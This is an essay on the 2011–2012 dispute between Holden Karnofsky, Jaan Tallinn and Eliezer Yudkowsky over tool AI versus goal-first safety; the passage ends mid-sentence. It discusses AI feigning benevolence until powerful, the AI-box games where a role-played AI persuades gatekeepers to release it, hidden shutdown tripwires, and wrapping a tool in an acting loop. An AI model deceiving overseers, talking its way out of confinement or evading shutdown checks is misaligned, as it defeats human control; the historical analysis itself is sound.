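# From the 2012 tool-AI objection to the 2024 if-then commitments proposal

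## The dispute over goals and restraints, and the people in it

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit whose staff thought a future artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. They thought the way to prevent this was to work out in advance how to give such a system the right goals. Karnofsky thought this plan would increase the danger. He preferred "tool AI", which works out options and reports them to a person, over "agent AI", which chooses actions and carries them out. Twelve years later he was arguing for if-then commitments. These are promises or rules that if an AI model has some dangerous capability, particular safeguards must be in place, and the developer must hold back development or release if they are not.

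In both proposals, Karnofsky looks for safety somewhere other than in the AI's goals, so the later one could be read as a more developed version of the earlier one. Whether that reading is right depends on what the Singularity Institute claimed, why it had so little faith in restraints, and what sort of restraint Karnofsky had in mind each time.

### The argument for getting the goals right first

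The Institute's case is easiest to follow as a chain. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the 2012 critique, laid it out in six steps, which he offered as his own impression of what the Institute believed:

1. Within 20 to 100 years someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way.
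2. The AGI will probably have a utility function and act so as to maximize it.
3. Its intelligence will give it the power to reshape the world to that end, and people will be unable to stop it.
4. So the utility function has to fit reasonably well with what humans want. An AGI with such a function is "Friendly" and changes the world for the better; one without it in effect wipes humanity out.
5. A utility function will be Unfriendly unless its designers take great care, because the things humans value are a tiny part of all the things that are possible.
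6. Someone must therefore develop a "Friendliness theory", which would show before the first AGI runs that its goals are safe.

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system ranks as better. A system that maximizes it works out, for each action *a* open to it, the expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where the sum runs over the outcomes *o*, P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is the number the function assigns. It then takes the action with the highest total. Whatever U leaves out counts for nothing, however much people care about it. The stock illustration, already in circulation by 2001, was an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, which converts the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone along the way. No malice enters into it. The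 function scored a proof and did not score people.

The Institute's own summary is a little more guarded than Karnofsky's. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that *many* AIs would converge on a tendency to maximize some goal, and that the danger came from competition for resources, because human survival takes energy that such a system might use for something else. They added two points that are important for restraints. First, an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour under observation would be weak evidence of safety. Second, an AI able to do AI research could improve itself, and there might already be enough hardware to run many fast copies of it, so it might far surpass human ability before researchers or governments had adequate safety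 measures ready.

The argument depends most on step 3. If people could stop a misbehaving AGI, they could find out that its goals were wrong, switch it off and try again, which is how engineers get most things right. The demand that the goals be correct before the system runs follows only if there is no second attempt. Karnofsky, however, mainly attacked step 2, the assumption that a very capable AI must be a maximizer.

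The word "Friendly" can mislead, because it referred to what the system does to people, not to manner or companionship. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which revised what the goal itself should be, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would have been a more accurate name than anything with "intelligence" in it.

### Why Yudkowsky expected restraints to fail

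Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes as a co-founder of the Institute, wrote most of the texts behind this argument. An obvious reply is that one could run the AI on a sealed computer, let it talk only to its programmers, and release it only after it has proved safe. Yudkowsky rejects this for several kinds of reasons, some stronger than others.

One is a rule of engineering caution. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design document, compared the designer of an AI to the builder of a toll bridge. A conservative accountant would expect half the forecast traffic, but a conservative engineer should plan for ten times the forecast, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, the designer of a Friendly AI should assume that it will go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that nobody will be able to pull the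 plug on the first version, and that no one can constrain it by force. Yudkowsky also believed that a very fast rise was most likely, but the rule does not depend on that belief. By itself, the rule is a reason not to rely on a box, but it does not justify leaving the box out.

He had another reason for thinking that restraints did harm. He wrote that layers of safeguards deal with events long after the real failure: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." Suppose the programmers impose a rule that conflicts with the AI's other goals. Since the AI can rewrite its own code, they need an inhibition to protect the rule, another to protect that inhibition, and then more to interrupt the AI whenever its reasoning leads towards a new way around them. Before long, the programmers see every gain in its ability as a threat. He called this the Adversarial Swamp.

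The alternative was an AI that would itself refuse to become dangerous. The Institute's usual example was Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. On this view, an AI with a safe goal would protect that goal, so Yudkowsky and colleagues denied that the task was to add a conscience to an AI that preferred something else. Yudkowsky did accept safeguards that a Friendly AI would agree to, such as protection against a hardware error corrupting its goals. He even allowed for a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers slow the AI's self-improvement, provided they did not take so long that a less careful project overtook them.

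The swamp argument assumes that a system understands its own workings well enough to alter them at will, and it is weaker for a system that cannot. It also assumes that designers can get the goals right, because a designer who gives up on restraints has nothing else to rely on.

The human guard is another weakness of confining an AI to a box. In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to show that a box fails even if the hardware is perfect, because somebody has to talk to the AI inside. He played the AI over a text channel, and a volunteer who was sure no argument could sway him played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper for holding out for at least two hours, offering $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. Both gatekeepers let him out. The rules he published after the second game barred the AI player from offering anything of real value and counted only a voluntary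 release. A gatekeeper who accepted, say, a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape had not yet lost. Neither player was ever to reveal what had been said.

The first two games are thin evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called it "strictly anecdotal". The transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the two men, who had almost nothing at stake. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. The games do counter the claim that made people comfortable with boxes, that one can always just say no. If a human can sometimes talk his way out, it would be rash to count on a far more intelligent system failing to. But each game tested a single gatekeeper with sole authority over the release. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a variant for somebody else to try.

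His case against restraining the *developers* is separate and political. The policy chapter of the 2001 document rejects both regulation and "relinquishment", the proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that humanity should give up certain technologies altogether. Yudkowsky argued that relinquishment required a "we" that did not exist. If the law-abiding countries stopped, computing power would keep getting cheaper until a defiant state, then a faction, then a lone hacker could build AI instead. He thought regulation would hand the problem to committees that understood it less well than the leading researchers did. He also doubted that anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed.

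That last doubt applies only to laws that require good goals, which an inspector cannot see. In the same passage, Yudkowsky granted that some safety rules are fairly easy to verify, such as a guideline that self-replicating machines should carry their blueprints in encrypted form. A rule that a company must secure its AI model, or test it before release, is more like that guideline than like a law requiring good goals. The worry about defiant states and factions still applies to such a rule.

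Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, called the Institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error. Yudkowsky later took a milder tone. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) allowed that global political change was possible, but thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars for a project. In its 2010 summary, the Institute likewise expected a restrictive treaty to be hard to enforce because anyone who broke it stood to gain so much.

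### Three kinds of restraint

A restraint is a limit on what an AI may do, who may use it, or when a developer may build or release it, and it is meant to hold even if the AI's goals are wrong. This report has so far grouped boxes, laws and moratoria together, though they are rather different. Three kinds of restraint recur in the dispute.

Some restraints limit the AI's own actions. One is the sealed box, and an "oracle AI", which only answers questions, is usually pictured as an agent kept in one. Tool AI belongs here too, although Karnofsky insisted that it was not a confined agent, because its programmers never write the instruction to carry anything out. Restraints of this kind have to withstand the AI, so they are the ones that Yudkowsky's arguments about superior intelligence challenge directly.

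Other restraints limit people. A company may block requests for help with a weapon, or guard its computers so that nobody can steal the model. The opponent is then a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, perhaps formidable but familiar, and the AI itself may be perfectly docile. Goals-first thinking has less to offer against this danger if "good goals" just means doing what the user asks. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, by contrast, was supposed to refuse harmful orders, even from its own programmers. Some restraints on people also depend on the model's dispositions. This is true when a company trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a separate filter that screens requests would work whatever the model was inclined to do.

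The remaining kind of restraint bars the developer from training the next model, or releasing the current one, until some condition is met. It has to hold despite pressure from competitors and investors, and despite the developer's own optimism. Even technically sound containment is useless if the company removes it when a rival launches a product.

In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky distinguished "misuse risks", in which people use a powerful AI for bad ends, from "accident risks", in which a system pursues its assigned goals in harmful ways its makers did not intend. Limits on what an AI can do mostly address accidents, limits on who can use it mostly address misuse, and delaying training or release can address either. Two people who both favour "restraint" may therefore be trying to prevent different risks.

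### The organizations, and Karnofsky's writings by date

Some organizations changed their names over the period, which makes the older texts confusing. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, often shortened to SIAI or SI, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It was using the new name by the time it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It has since reissued its older papers with the new name on the cover, so a document from 2001 can carry the later name.

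GiveWell began with charities in fields such as international aid. It then set up GiveWell Labs, which could consider any form of gift in any sector. GiveWell Labs grew into the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder later renamed Open Philanthropy and now called Coefficient Giving.

Karnofsky first published a verdict on the Institute in June 2010, in a short GiveWell blog post titled *Singularity Summit*. He wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. In the comments that August, he explained that he was uneasy partly because the arguments for giving to such causes sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world. He trusted projects with tangible results in the short or medium term more, because they could be checked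 against reality. In 2011 he interviewed the Institute's representatives and held a long exchange with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters, in which he first worked out the idea of a tool AI. In January 2012 he confirmed the three points of his 2010 post.

In 2012, Karnofsky posted the critique only on LessWrong, the discussion site where the Institute's supporters gathered. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which supported the decision not to recommend the Institute. But he wrote that readers should attribute the arguments, including the tool-AI objection, to him alone, since colleagues who shared his conclusion had not necessarily examined each one.

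By 2016 he was writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, and in the post on misuse and accidents he announced that AI risk would be one of its major priorities for the year. He saw at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This time he said his views were fairly, though not perfectly, representative of those of the staff who worked on the subject.

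The 2024 paper on if-then commitments again came from a different institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington where Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar. It was not an Open Philanthropy publication, so it is not a statement of what that funder would pay for. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, the AI company whose safety policy is a leading example of such commitments in use, so his later remarks on that policy are those of an employee.

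In both 2012 and 2024, Holden Karnofsky argued against relying entirely on an AI's goals. His 2012 proposal limited what the AI itself would do, while his 2024 proposal limited what a company might do with an AI it had built or was about to build. He may or may not have had the same idea in mind both times.

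## The tool-AI objection of 2011 and 2012

The idea of a tool AI came out of Karnofsky's search for somebody who could change his mind. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute, which then spent about $500,000 a year. According to Karnofsky's notes of the meeting (2011), he already accepted that an unfriendly AI could destroy humanity and that a Friendly one would do enormous good if it came first, but he doubted that this team's work would help. Impressive people spoke at the Institute's conferences, but few of them endorsed its mission, and it had no patents or successful products to show an outsider. The staff mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas, found none, and become a donor. Karnofsky said that talking with Tallinn might help.

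Karnofsky ruled out one argument in advance. Some supporters had told him that, with so much at stake, even an infinitesimal chance of success made the Institute worth funding. He called this Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by promising a reward so vast that the victim feels unable to ignore it. He objected to paying when nobody had grounds for any figure, however small. In the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post, he had written that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths (one expected death) if he had high confidence in the figures. The Institute's staff agreed with him, so the remaining question was whether their picture of the future was likely enough to plan around.

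That discussion began with a phone call on 10 May 2011 and continued by email until 24 June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) describe the tool design in more detail than the 2012 post does, and are franker about its dangers. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in the call and reviewed a draft of the 2012 post.

### Tripwires, and Facebook before the Internet

On the call, Karnofsky asked what the Institute had produced that would help make AI safe. Tallinn thought its main achievement was pointing out the problem, and he wanted it to build more practical tools. His example was the "tripwire", an automatic mechanism that would escape an AGI's notice and shut it down if its behaviour strayed from expected norms. Such a tripwire is a restraint on the AI itself, and it works only while the AI fails to find it. (In 2024 Karnofsky used the word differently, for a level of dangerous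 ability that obliges a company to put safeguards in place.)

Tallinn admitted that the value of such tools was hard to judge because nobody knew how long it would be before they were needed. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue, and compared the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before computers existed. He repeated the comparison in 2012 about some of the Institute's work in general. His point was that people who had never seen the machine were poorly equipped to design its off switch, not that shutting down a misbehaving AI would be wrong. Someone could consistently hold that view in 2011 and ask for shutdown mechanisms once such a machine existed.

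Tallinn compared himself to a man with a terminal disease, for whom working on an unpromising cure is better than doing nothing. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits. When he compared the task to defusing a bomb, Amodei objected, saying that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what people expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky preferred to imagine a real bomb and a group of people who knew nothing about bombs, whose ideas would be of no use to the bomb squad that might be on its way.

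Both replies depend on better-informed people arriving in time. Karnofsky expected them because he thought that in any field, including the study of intelligence, a human working with a computer would surpass unaided humans before a computer did so alone. He therefore expected researchers with better tools to redo the Institute's work, quickly and well, before anyone built an AGI. Tallinn granted that this could happen but did not want to count on it. He saw at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades. Karnofsky found that estimate reasonable but said the date was not the point, because he expected many revolutionary specialized AIs to come first even if AGI arrived within 20 years.

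### A proof that nobody can test

Karnofsky began the 2012 post's case against the Institute with a hypothetical highly favorable to it. The Institute has built a vastly superhuman AGI and has a formal argument, which it believes is airtight, that the AGI's utility function is Friendly. 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. Karnofsky estimated that if the Institute then switched the AGI on, there would be over a 90% chance of an outcome as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

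Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He quoted Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, who pointed to cryptography, where researchers have spent decades learning to prove schemes secure and still find errors in their proofs or in their formal definitions of security. Karnofsky thought an AGI could fail in more ways than a cryptographic scheme. The formal goal might not match its programmers' values, or those values might turn out to be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Even if the goal was fine, the AGI's model of the world might have a flaw that emerged only after it had made large changes to its surroundings.

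So four things all have to be right: the proof, the match between the formal goal and the intended values, the values themselves, and the model of the world. If they are independent and each has a 56% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.56⁴, or about 10%, which is Karnofsky's figure. If each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds about 66% of the time, and it would take 22 separate points of failure to bring that down to 10%. So to reach his estimate, Karnofsky must either have low confidence in each step or believe there are many more steps than he listed. He did say there were probably kinds of failure he had not thought of.

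The number was based on the general principle that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and the Institute proposed to go without any in the one case where a mistake could not be corrected. Karnofsky judged the organization by the same standard. In 2011 he had urged its staff to turn their insights into something harmless that they could sell, such as speech recognition or translation software, partly because the market would then test whether they had any insights. They answered that publishing generally useful knowledge about building AGI could itself be dangerous.

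The Institute could accept much of this and continue its work. It already held that a small error in the goal would be fatal, and if somebody is going to build an agent AGI anyway, a 10% chance of survival is better than none. Karnofsky recognized this, writing that he had so far shown only that Friendliness theory could reduce the danger by a limited amount at best. To argue that the Institute was making things worse, he had to show that it was neglecting a safer alternative.

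### How the Google Maps design works

The alternative was familiar software such as Google Maps, which plans routes far better than most people. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings to get another. The program takes no further action, and the driver decides whether to go.

In an email of 18 May 2011, Karnofsky sketched an AGI on this plan as a few lines of code, which Tallinn and he called the "Google Maps AGI". In words, it does the following:

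1. It reads the user's request and turns it into a scoring rule, *U*. Karnofsky thought this needed only a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants.
2. It takes a fixed set of possible actions, *A*, and a fixed body of data, *D*, larger than any human could process.
3. For each action *a* in *A*, it predicts the outcome.
4. It scores the predicted outcome with *U* and keeps the action if it beats the best one so far.
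5. It reports the winner through a display like a route map, which breaks the plan into parts and shows the results to expect at different times and under different assumptions.

The first four steps come to a single calculation:

*a*\* = the action *a* in *A* that maximizes *U*(predict(*a*, *D*)).

A tool then runs *report*(*a*\*), while an agent runs *execute*(*a*\*). All the earlier steps can be identical. In his 2012 post, Karnofsky described two instruction sets that both begin "calculate which action would maximize parameter P" but end differently. He claimed that programmers could choose the ending in most or all modern software. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its leading candidates with a score for each instead.

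Karnofsky said in 2012 that a tool AI had no utility function that it sought to maximize, although his own code from 2011 contains a variable called `utility_function`. The two are compatible because the program uses that function only to rank options for one request, and no line of the code tells it to change the world to score higher on it. The program loses nothing if the user rejects the plan, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to deceive anyone. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would not rank a bad plan first to achieve a goal of its own.

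He used the same point to distinguish tools from two kinds of oracle AI: one confined to a box, and one built as an agent with a carefully designed goal of answering helpfully. He thought that goal would probably be as hard to specify as Friendliness itself. In his view, a tool doesn't need to be confined and has no goal that a designer must specify correctly.

Karnofsky thought a tool should be the default picture of a future AGI, because practically all existing software could run as one. He also suspected, though he said not with high confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. He acknowledged that some routes to AGI, such as copying a human brain into a computer and enhancing it without understanding how it works, might rule out a tool mode. But he argued that nobody could write a utility function into a system like that either,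 so the Institute's Friendliness theory would not help. He asked why programmers who did understand a system well enough to write its goal couldn't replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report.

This challenge to the Institute's 2012 plan is hard to answer, because the plan assumed the same degree of control. It is less reassuring to anyone who wants to know whether AGI will be safe. If the most capable systems turn out to have inner steps that their makers can't read or separate, the dilemma counts against both plans.

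Tallinn's doubts focused on the third step, prediction, which he called a rug under which Karnofsky had swept every potential problem. He argued that this step has to be at least as good as human thought, so it will contain powerful parts that might do things. He asked what would happen if somebody gave the oracle a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Something inside the oracle would work towards an answer and may know physics better than its makers do. He asked what would guarantee that the computation had no side effects. The Riemann Hypothesis story raises the same concern, although here the machine only has to answer a question.

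Karnofsky did not see why making predictions would be dangerous. A prediction estimates what an action would do without anyone performing it, and people make predictions all the time without disturbing the world. He pictured a formula that turns digital representations of the action and the data into a forecast, and computers already evaluate complicated formulas safely. The 2012 post quotes Yudkowsky's older essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, which argues that even a question-answering AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it must choose what to learn and find good answers among an immense number of bad ones. Karnofsky called the passage vague and said it did not address his comparison to ordinary software.

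One early commenter under *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, the LessWrong post that announced the exchange, objected that there are too many possible designs for a program to try them all. A plan of ten steps with 100 options at each step has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, versions, and a machine that scored a billion a second would need over 3,000 years to get through them. A practical tool therefore has to search selectively, which takes a good deal of machinery that isn't shown by the words "for each". The same commenter argued that if the program also predicts the consequences of its own answer, and picks the answer with the best ones, it is already an agent whose actions are answers. Karnofsky's code scores the results of the user's action, not those of the report. But keeping the two apart takes care in a system that predicts the whole world, since the report is part of that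 world.

### A short loop turns the tool into an agent

Tallinn had another reply, which works even if the prediction step is perfectly safe. On 13 May, before Karnofsky had written out his code, Tallinn considered an oracle that was able to improve itself but for some reason did not. He called it inherently unstable, because somebody could connect it to a trivial "master program" with a measurable goal. In outline:

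- ask the tool which action best serves the goal;
- carry out that action;
- add the results to the data;
- go back to the beginning.

A tool becomes part of an agent when a program repeatedly queries it and acts on its answers, even though the tool's own code is unchanged. The program supplies the goal that Karnofsky had kept out of the tool's design. Tallinn's example was a master program that repeatedly queries the tool about which packets of data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. The tool correctly answers each question about packets without having that goal itself.

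Tallinn later asked whether Karnofsky agreed that such a conversion was rather trivial. "Probably though not definitely", Karnofsky answered. He thought a program that could only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. But he also thought it was probably correct that a greater intelligence would find a way, as humans had found ways to kill elephants.

Karnofsky conceded most of the technical points, and his defence came to depend on how people would behave. He had written that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, which is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Once he had granted that the loop was probably trivial to write, he could argue only that it wouldn't be tempting. Tallinn thought it would be very tempting, because groups with competing tools would want to cut the time each tool sat idle until a human read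 its last report. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, since a reckless group with the first tool would probably win outright with or without the loop.

When Karnofsky published the exchange, he concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and how people would use a given sort of AI than about computer science. That seems right about the loop. Nothing in the code prevents anyone from adding it, so a tool's safety depends on whether its owners add it, which a programmer can't determine by inspecting the software.

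### The danger from the user

Early in the emails, Karnofsky described a tool AGI as two lines of code, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. He called it "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more that a human would use it to take control of the world than that somebody would connect it to a mindless maximizer.

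He argued that even a greedy or unethical owner of such a machine would prefer a tool, for the same reasons as everyone else. If he were that owner, he wrote, he would immediately try to take over. He would ask the machine for superweapons, and having it switched on a day before anyone else might be a decisive advantage. The last thing he would do is let it rewrite itself beyond recognition and act on its own, especially if he had read the Institute's warnings. He also wouldn't trust a Friendliness theory if one were available, because nobody could have high enough confidence in it.

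Tallinn took this to mean that they roughly agreed a tool AGI was not safe. Karnofsky replied that he thought it would be safe if the user had good intentions, and in particular if the user was willing to accept checks and balances from other people. That condition is a large restraint on people, which neither the code nor a utility function supplies. Somebody has to decide who may operate the most powerful machine in the world and stop everybody else from getting it.

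Little of this reached the 2012 post, where Karnofsky wrote that tools, "while dangerous", were much safer than agents. He did discuss a related problem, which he called the race for power. Some people had told him that humans would build agents anyway to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that, by conventional wisdom, it is extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure that it will do its job helpfully. A programmer who unleashed an agent to gain power would be ignoring that wisdom out of greed, and would not apply Friendliness theory either, because it would slow the project down just as testing would. He concluded that the right response was "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs".

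Karnofsky did not say who would take these measures, whether they would be legal or physical, or how anybody would recognize an unsafe agent before its launch. Yudkowsky's old objection to relinquishment, that there was no "we" to carry it out, applies fully here. The measures also cover only agents, although Karnofsky's worries of the year before gave just as much reason to keep a tool AGI away from thieves and tyrants. Still, his mention of them shows that even in 2012 he did not expect software design alone to make AI safe, and that he wanted somebody to restrain the developer where design could not help.

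Karnofsky's picture of the racing programmer is too simple, though. A team may hurry because it sincerely believes that its agent is safe, or that a worse team is a month behind, rather than out of greed. Such a team might well use a Friendliness theory if it had one, so the theory is more relevant to a race than he suggested. The team might also think that the security measures didn't apply to it.

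### Letting the tool do more

A tool that can only work with the data it has would be of limited use. Some of the people Karnofsky talked to objected that the AI may need more information to score its options well, and that collecting information is a kind of action. He answered that the tool takes its data set as fixed. It might have a small set of simple, safe actions that its programmers chose in advance, such as sending queries to Google. If it needs more data than that to do better, it can report what it suggests collecting and why, and people can decide.

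Karnofsky did not intend the limits on the AI's autonomy to be permanent. People could relax them over time "through an experimental and domain-specific process". For example, operators might first review every proposal to collect data, then let the AI skip human review for one part of the process once that part clearly works as intended, while still reviewing the rest. The 2012 plan was therefore less of a ban on agents than the word "tool" suggests. Karnofsky opposed giving an AI full autonomy at the start based on a theory, but he wrote that a tool mode could help people work towards a safe agent by experiment, and that a tool AGI would let them test any utility function they might later want to give an agent.

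The stepwise method depends on what its tests can show. The Institute had warned that an unsafe AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, in which case a clean record under review would prove little. Karnofsky could set this worry aside because he believed that a tool has no wants and therefore no reason to pretend, so his tests were meant to catch mistakes. If that belief is wrong, the tests are much weaker evidence, and each review step the operators drop brings the system closer to being an agent.

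Karnofsky treated self-improvement similarly. Many of the Institute's supporters expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and thought this process would inevitably produce an agent. He suggested that people could plug a tool into a self-improvement process that stopped after a set number of rounds, or at a set "intelligence threshold", and left them with a new tool. He did not say how anyone would measure the threshold, or what would happen if one round carried the system well past it.

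He doubted that a program could improve itself into general intelligence. He argued that a program can learn chess by playing millions of games against a simulator, even if its makers know only the rules, but that there is no simulator of the whole real world. Its makers would have to understand general intelligence before they could judge whether a change to its code had increased it, and by then they could build the AGI directly. He thought the AGI would probably use the human method of prediction on better hardware. It might not be able to improve that method much, because evolution had refined it through millions of years of trial and error, which the machine could not repeat.

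Tallinn thought this made the tool odd. Either it was worse than humans at something important, such as programming, and was safe only for that reason, or it was a full oracle that seemed safe because it was being pictured on narrow tasks. He did not share Karnofsky's respect for evolution, which had built brains from unsuitable materials, had selected for the survival of genes, and had produced human thought only recently, so he expected a machine to find easy improvements. He also expected its makers to ask for those improvements, because software teams are always short of good programmers. Karnofsky replied that they would use it in whatever ways were clearly safe, such as asking it for suggestions and considering them. He conceded a substantial probability that an AGI could improve its own prediction method, but saw an equally "substantial" probability that it could not.

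### Too many ANDs

On 24 June Tallinn tried to summarize Karnofsky's position. In his summary, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that, barring some other kind of disaster, the first AGI would be a tool like Google Maps, AND that it would have no side effects, AND that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10% chance on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing the other evidence.

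The heuristic is a matter of multiplication. If three conditions are independent and each has probability *p*, all three hold with probability *p*³:

| Chance of each condition | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|
| 99.7% | 99% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 46% | 10% |
| 22% | 1% |

To be 99% sure of the whole, Karnofsky would have had to be about 99.7% sure of each of the three conditions if they were independent. Even if they tend to hold together, he would have needed at least 99% for each, because the whole can't be more likely than its least likely part. Hardly anyone has grounds for such confidence about a machine that does not exist. The table is awkward for Tallinn too. To get below 10% with three conditions, one has to give each less than an even chance on average, and that takes real doubts about each condition, which the number of ANDs alone doesn't provide.

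Karnofsky said that the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for the moment. In his last email he explained that he thought the first AGI was overwhelmingly likely to be a tool, but that it was even more likely that specialized AIs would overtake the Institute's work before there was any AGI. He saw another strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and these conversations would seem silly in 50 years. He thought it was the Institute's usefulness that depended on many conditions all being true. He added that any prediction can be rephrased to sound as if it depends on indefinitely many conditions.

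An example with invented numbers shows why this changes the calculation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that specialized AIs make the Institute's theory obsolete. If they don't, suppose there is a 50% chance that the framework is wrong, and if it is right, an 80% chance that the first AGI is a safe tool. The probability that the theory matters is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 5%. Someone with these beliefs is 95% sure that the theory won't matter but only 80% sure about tools. So Tallinn's arithmetic was correct, but Karnofsky's conclusion could hold even with considerable doubt about the tool itself.

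The Institute could still have been a good use of money. A 5% chance of mattering to human survival is too large to count as a Pascal's Mugging, and a donor might gladly pay $500,000 a year for it. Tallinn had always argued along these lines. His case required an agent AGI to be likely enough to prepare for, even if it was not the most likely outcome. To reject that case, Karnofsky had to hold either that nobody could honestly estimate the probability or that the Institute's work would not help even if the situation it was meant for arose.

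Karnofsky made both arguments in the 2012 post. His remaining major objection was that the Institute's scenario is far more specific than it looks. He argued that computers already surpass humans in a growing number of respects, so Friendliness theory is relevant only if there is a sudden jump to AGI, which nobody had publicly argued for. Even after a jump, the distinction between intelligent and Friendly might not apply. As far as he could tell, Watson's makers had judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed human would, and the only test of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was whether it helped people. If programmers call a system intelligent only when it does what they consider good, a system they call intelligent may already be Friendly. He put the chance at over 90% that the Institute's contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical,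 irrelevant or unimportant. Amodei had voiced much the same suspicion on the call, saying the most likely possibility was that these concepts would not apply at all to what actually happened.

The post thus gives two probabilities of over 90%. The first is the chance of disaster if the Institute switches on an AGI that it believes to be Friendly, and the second is the chance that the Institute's central idea proves irrelevant. Karnofsky did not combine them, but together they give the theory less than a 10% chance of being relevant and, if it is relevant, less than a 10% chance of working, so the chance of both is under 1%. This does not account for the possibility that someone who would not use the theory builds an AGI first. Neither figure comes from data, but both show clearly how little he expected from the theory. They also commit him to more than the tool argument does, because a person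 could think tools much safer than agents and still expect an AI's goals to matter a great deal.

He had other doubts that he did not press. He thought it unclear whether AGI was near, whether it would be as powerful as the Institute thought, and whether an unfriendly AGI would attack people rather than bargain with them. He noted that humans are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them in many places, but have not managed it. He wrote that if he had only had doubts of this kind, he would have found the Institute's scenario likely enough to warrant investment.

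Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the post. He told Karnofsky that the post's complaints were generally either correct or mistakes that the Institute had never clearly rebutted in writing, and he counted the tool objection among the mistakes. Yudkowsky answered that objection in June 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he renamed tools "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

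## The replies: why a tool may not stay a tool

Karnofsky had claimed that tool AI would be much safer than an agent and that programmers would naturally build it. Either claim could be wrong on its own. If a tool is dangerous even when used as intended, it makes little difference that the program reports its plan instead of executing it. And if tools are safe but slower or weaker than agents, their safety helps only the people who choose them, and somebody has to stop everyone else from choosing agents. The replies from 2012 onwards dispute both claims, often in the same paragraph, and are stronger against the second.

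### What the Google Maps design leaves out

Yudkowsky mostly attacked the safety claim. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he went through the few lines of code in which Karnofsky had sketched his "Google Maps AGI" and picked out four parts that the code names without explaining. He called them "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work:

- the part that grasps what the user wants;
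- the model of the world that predicts what each action would do;
- the planner that finds a good action without trying them all;
- the part that explains the result to the user.

Real route-finders show why the planner matters. A standard method called A\* search keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*,

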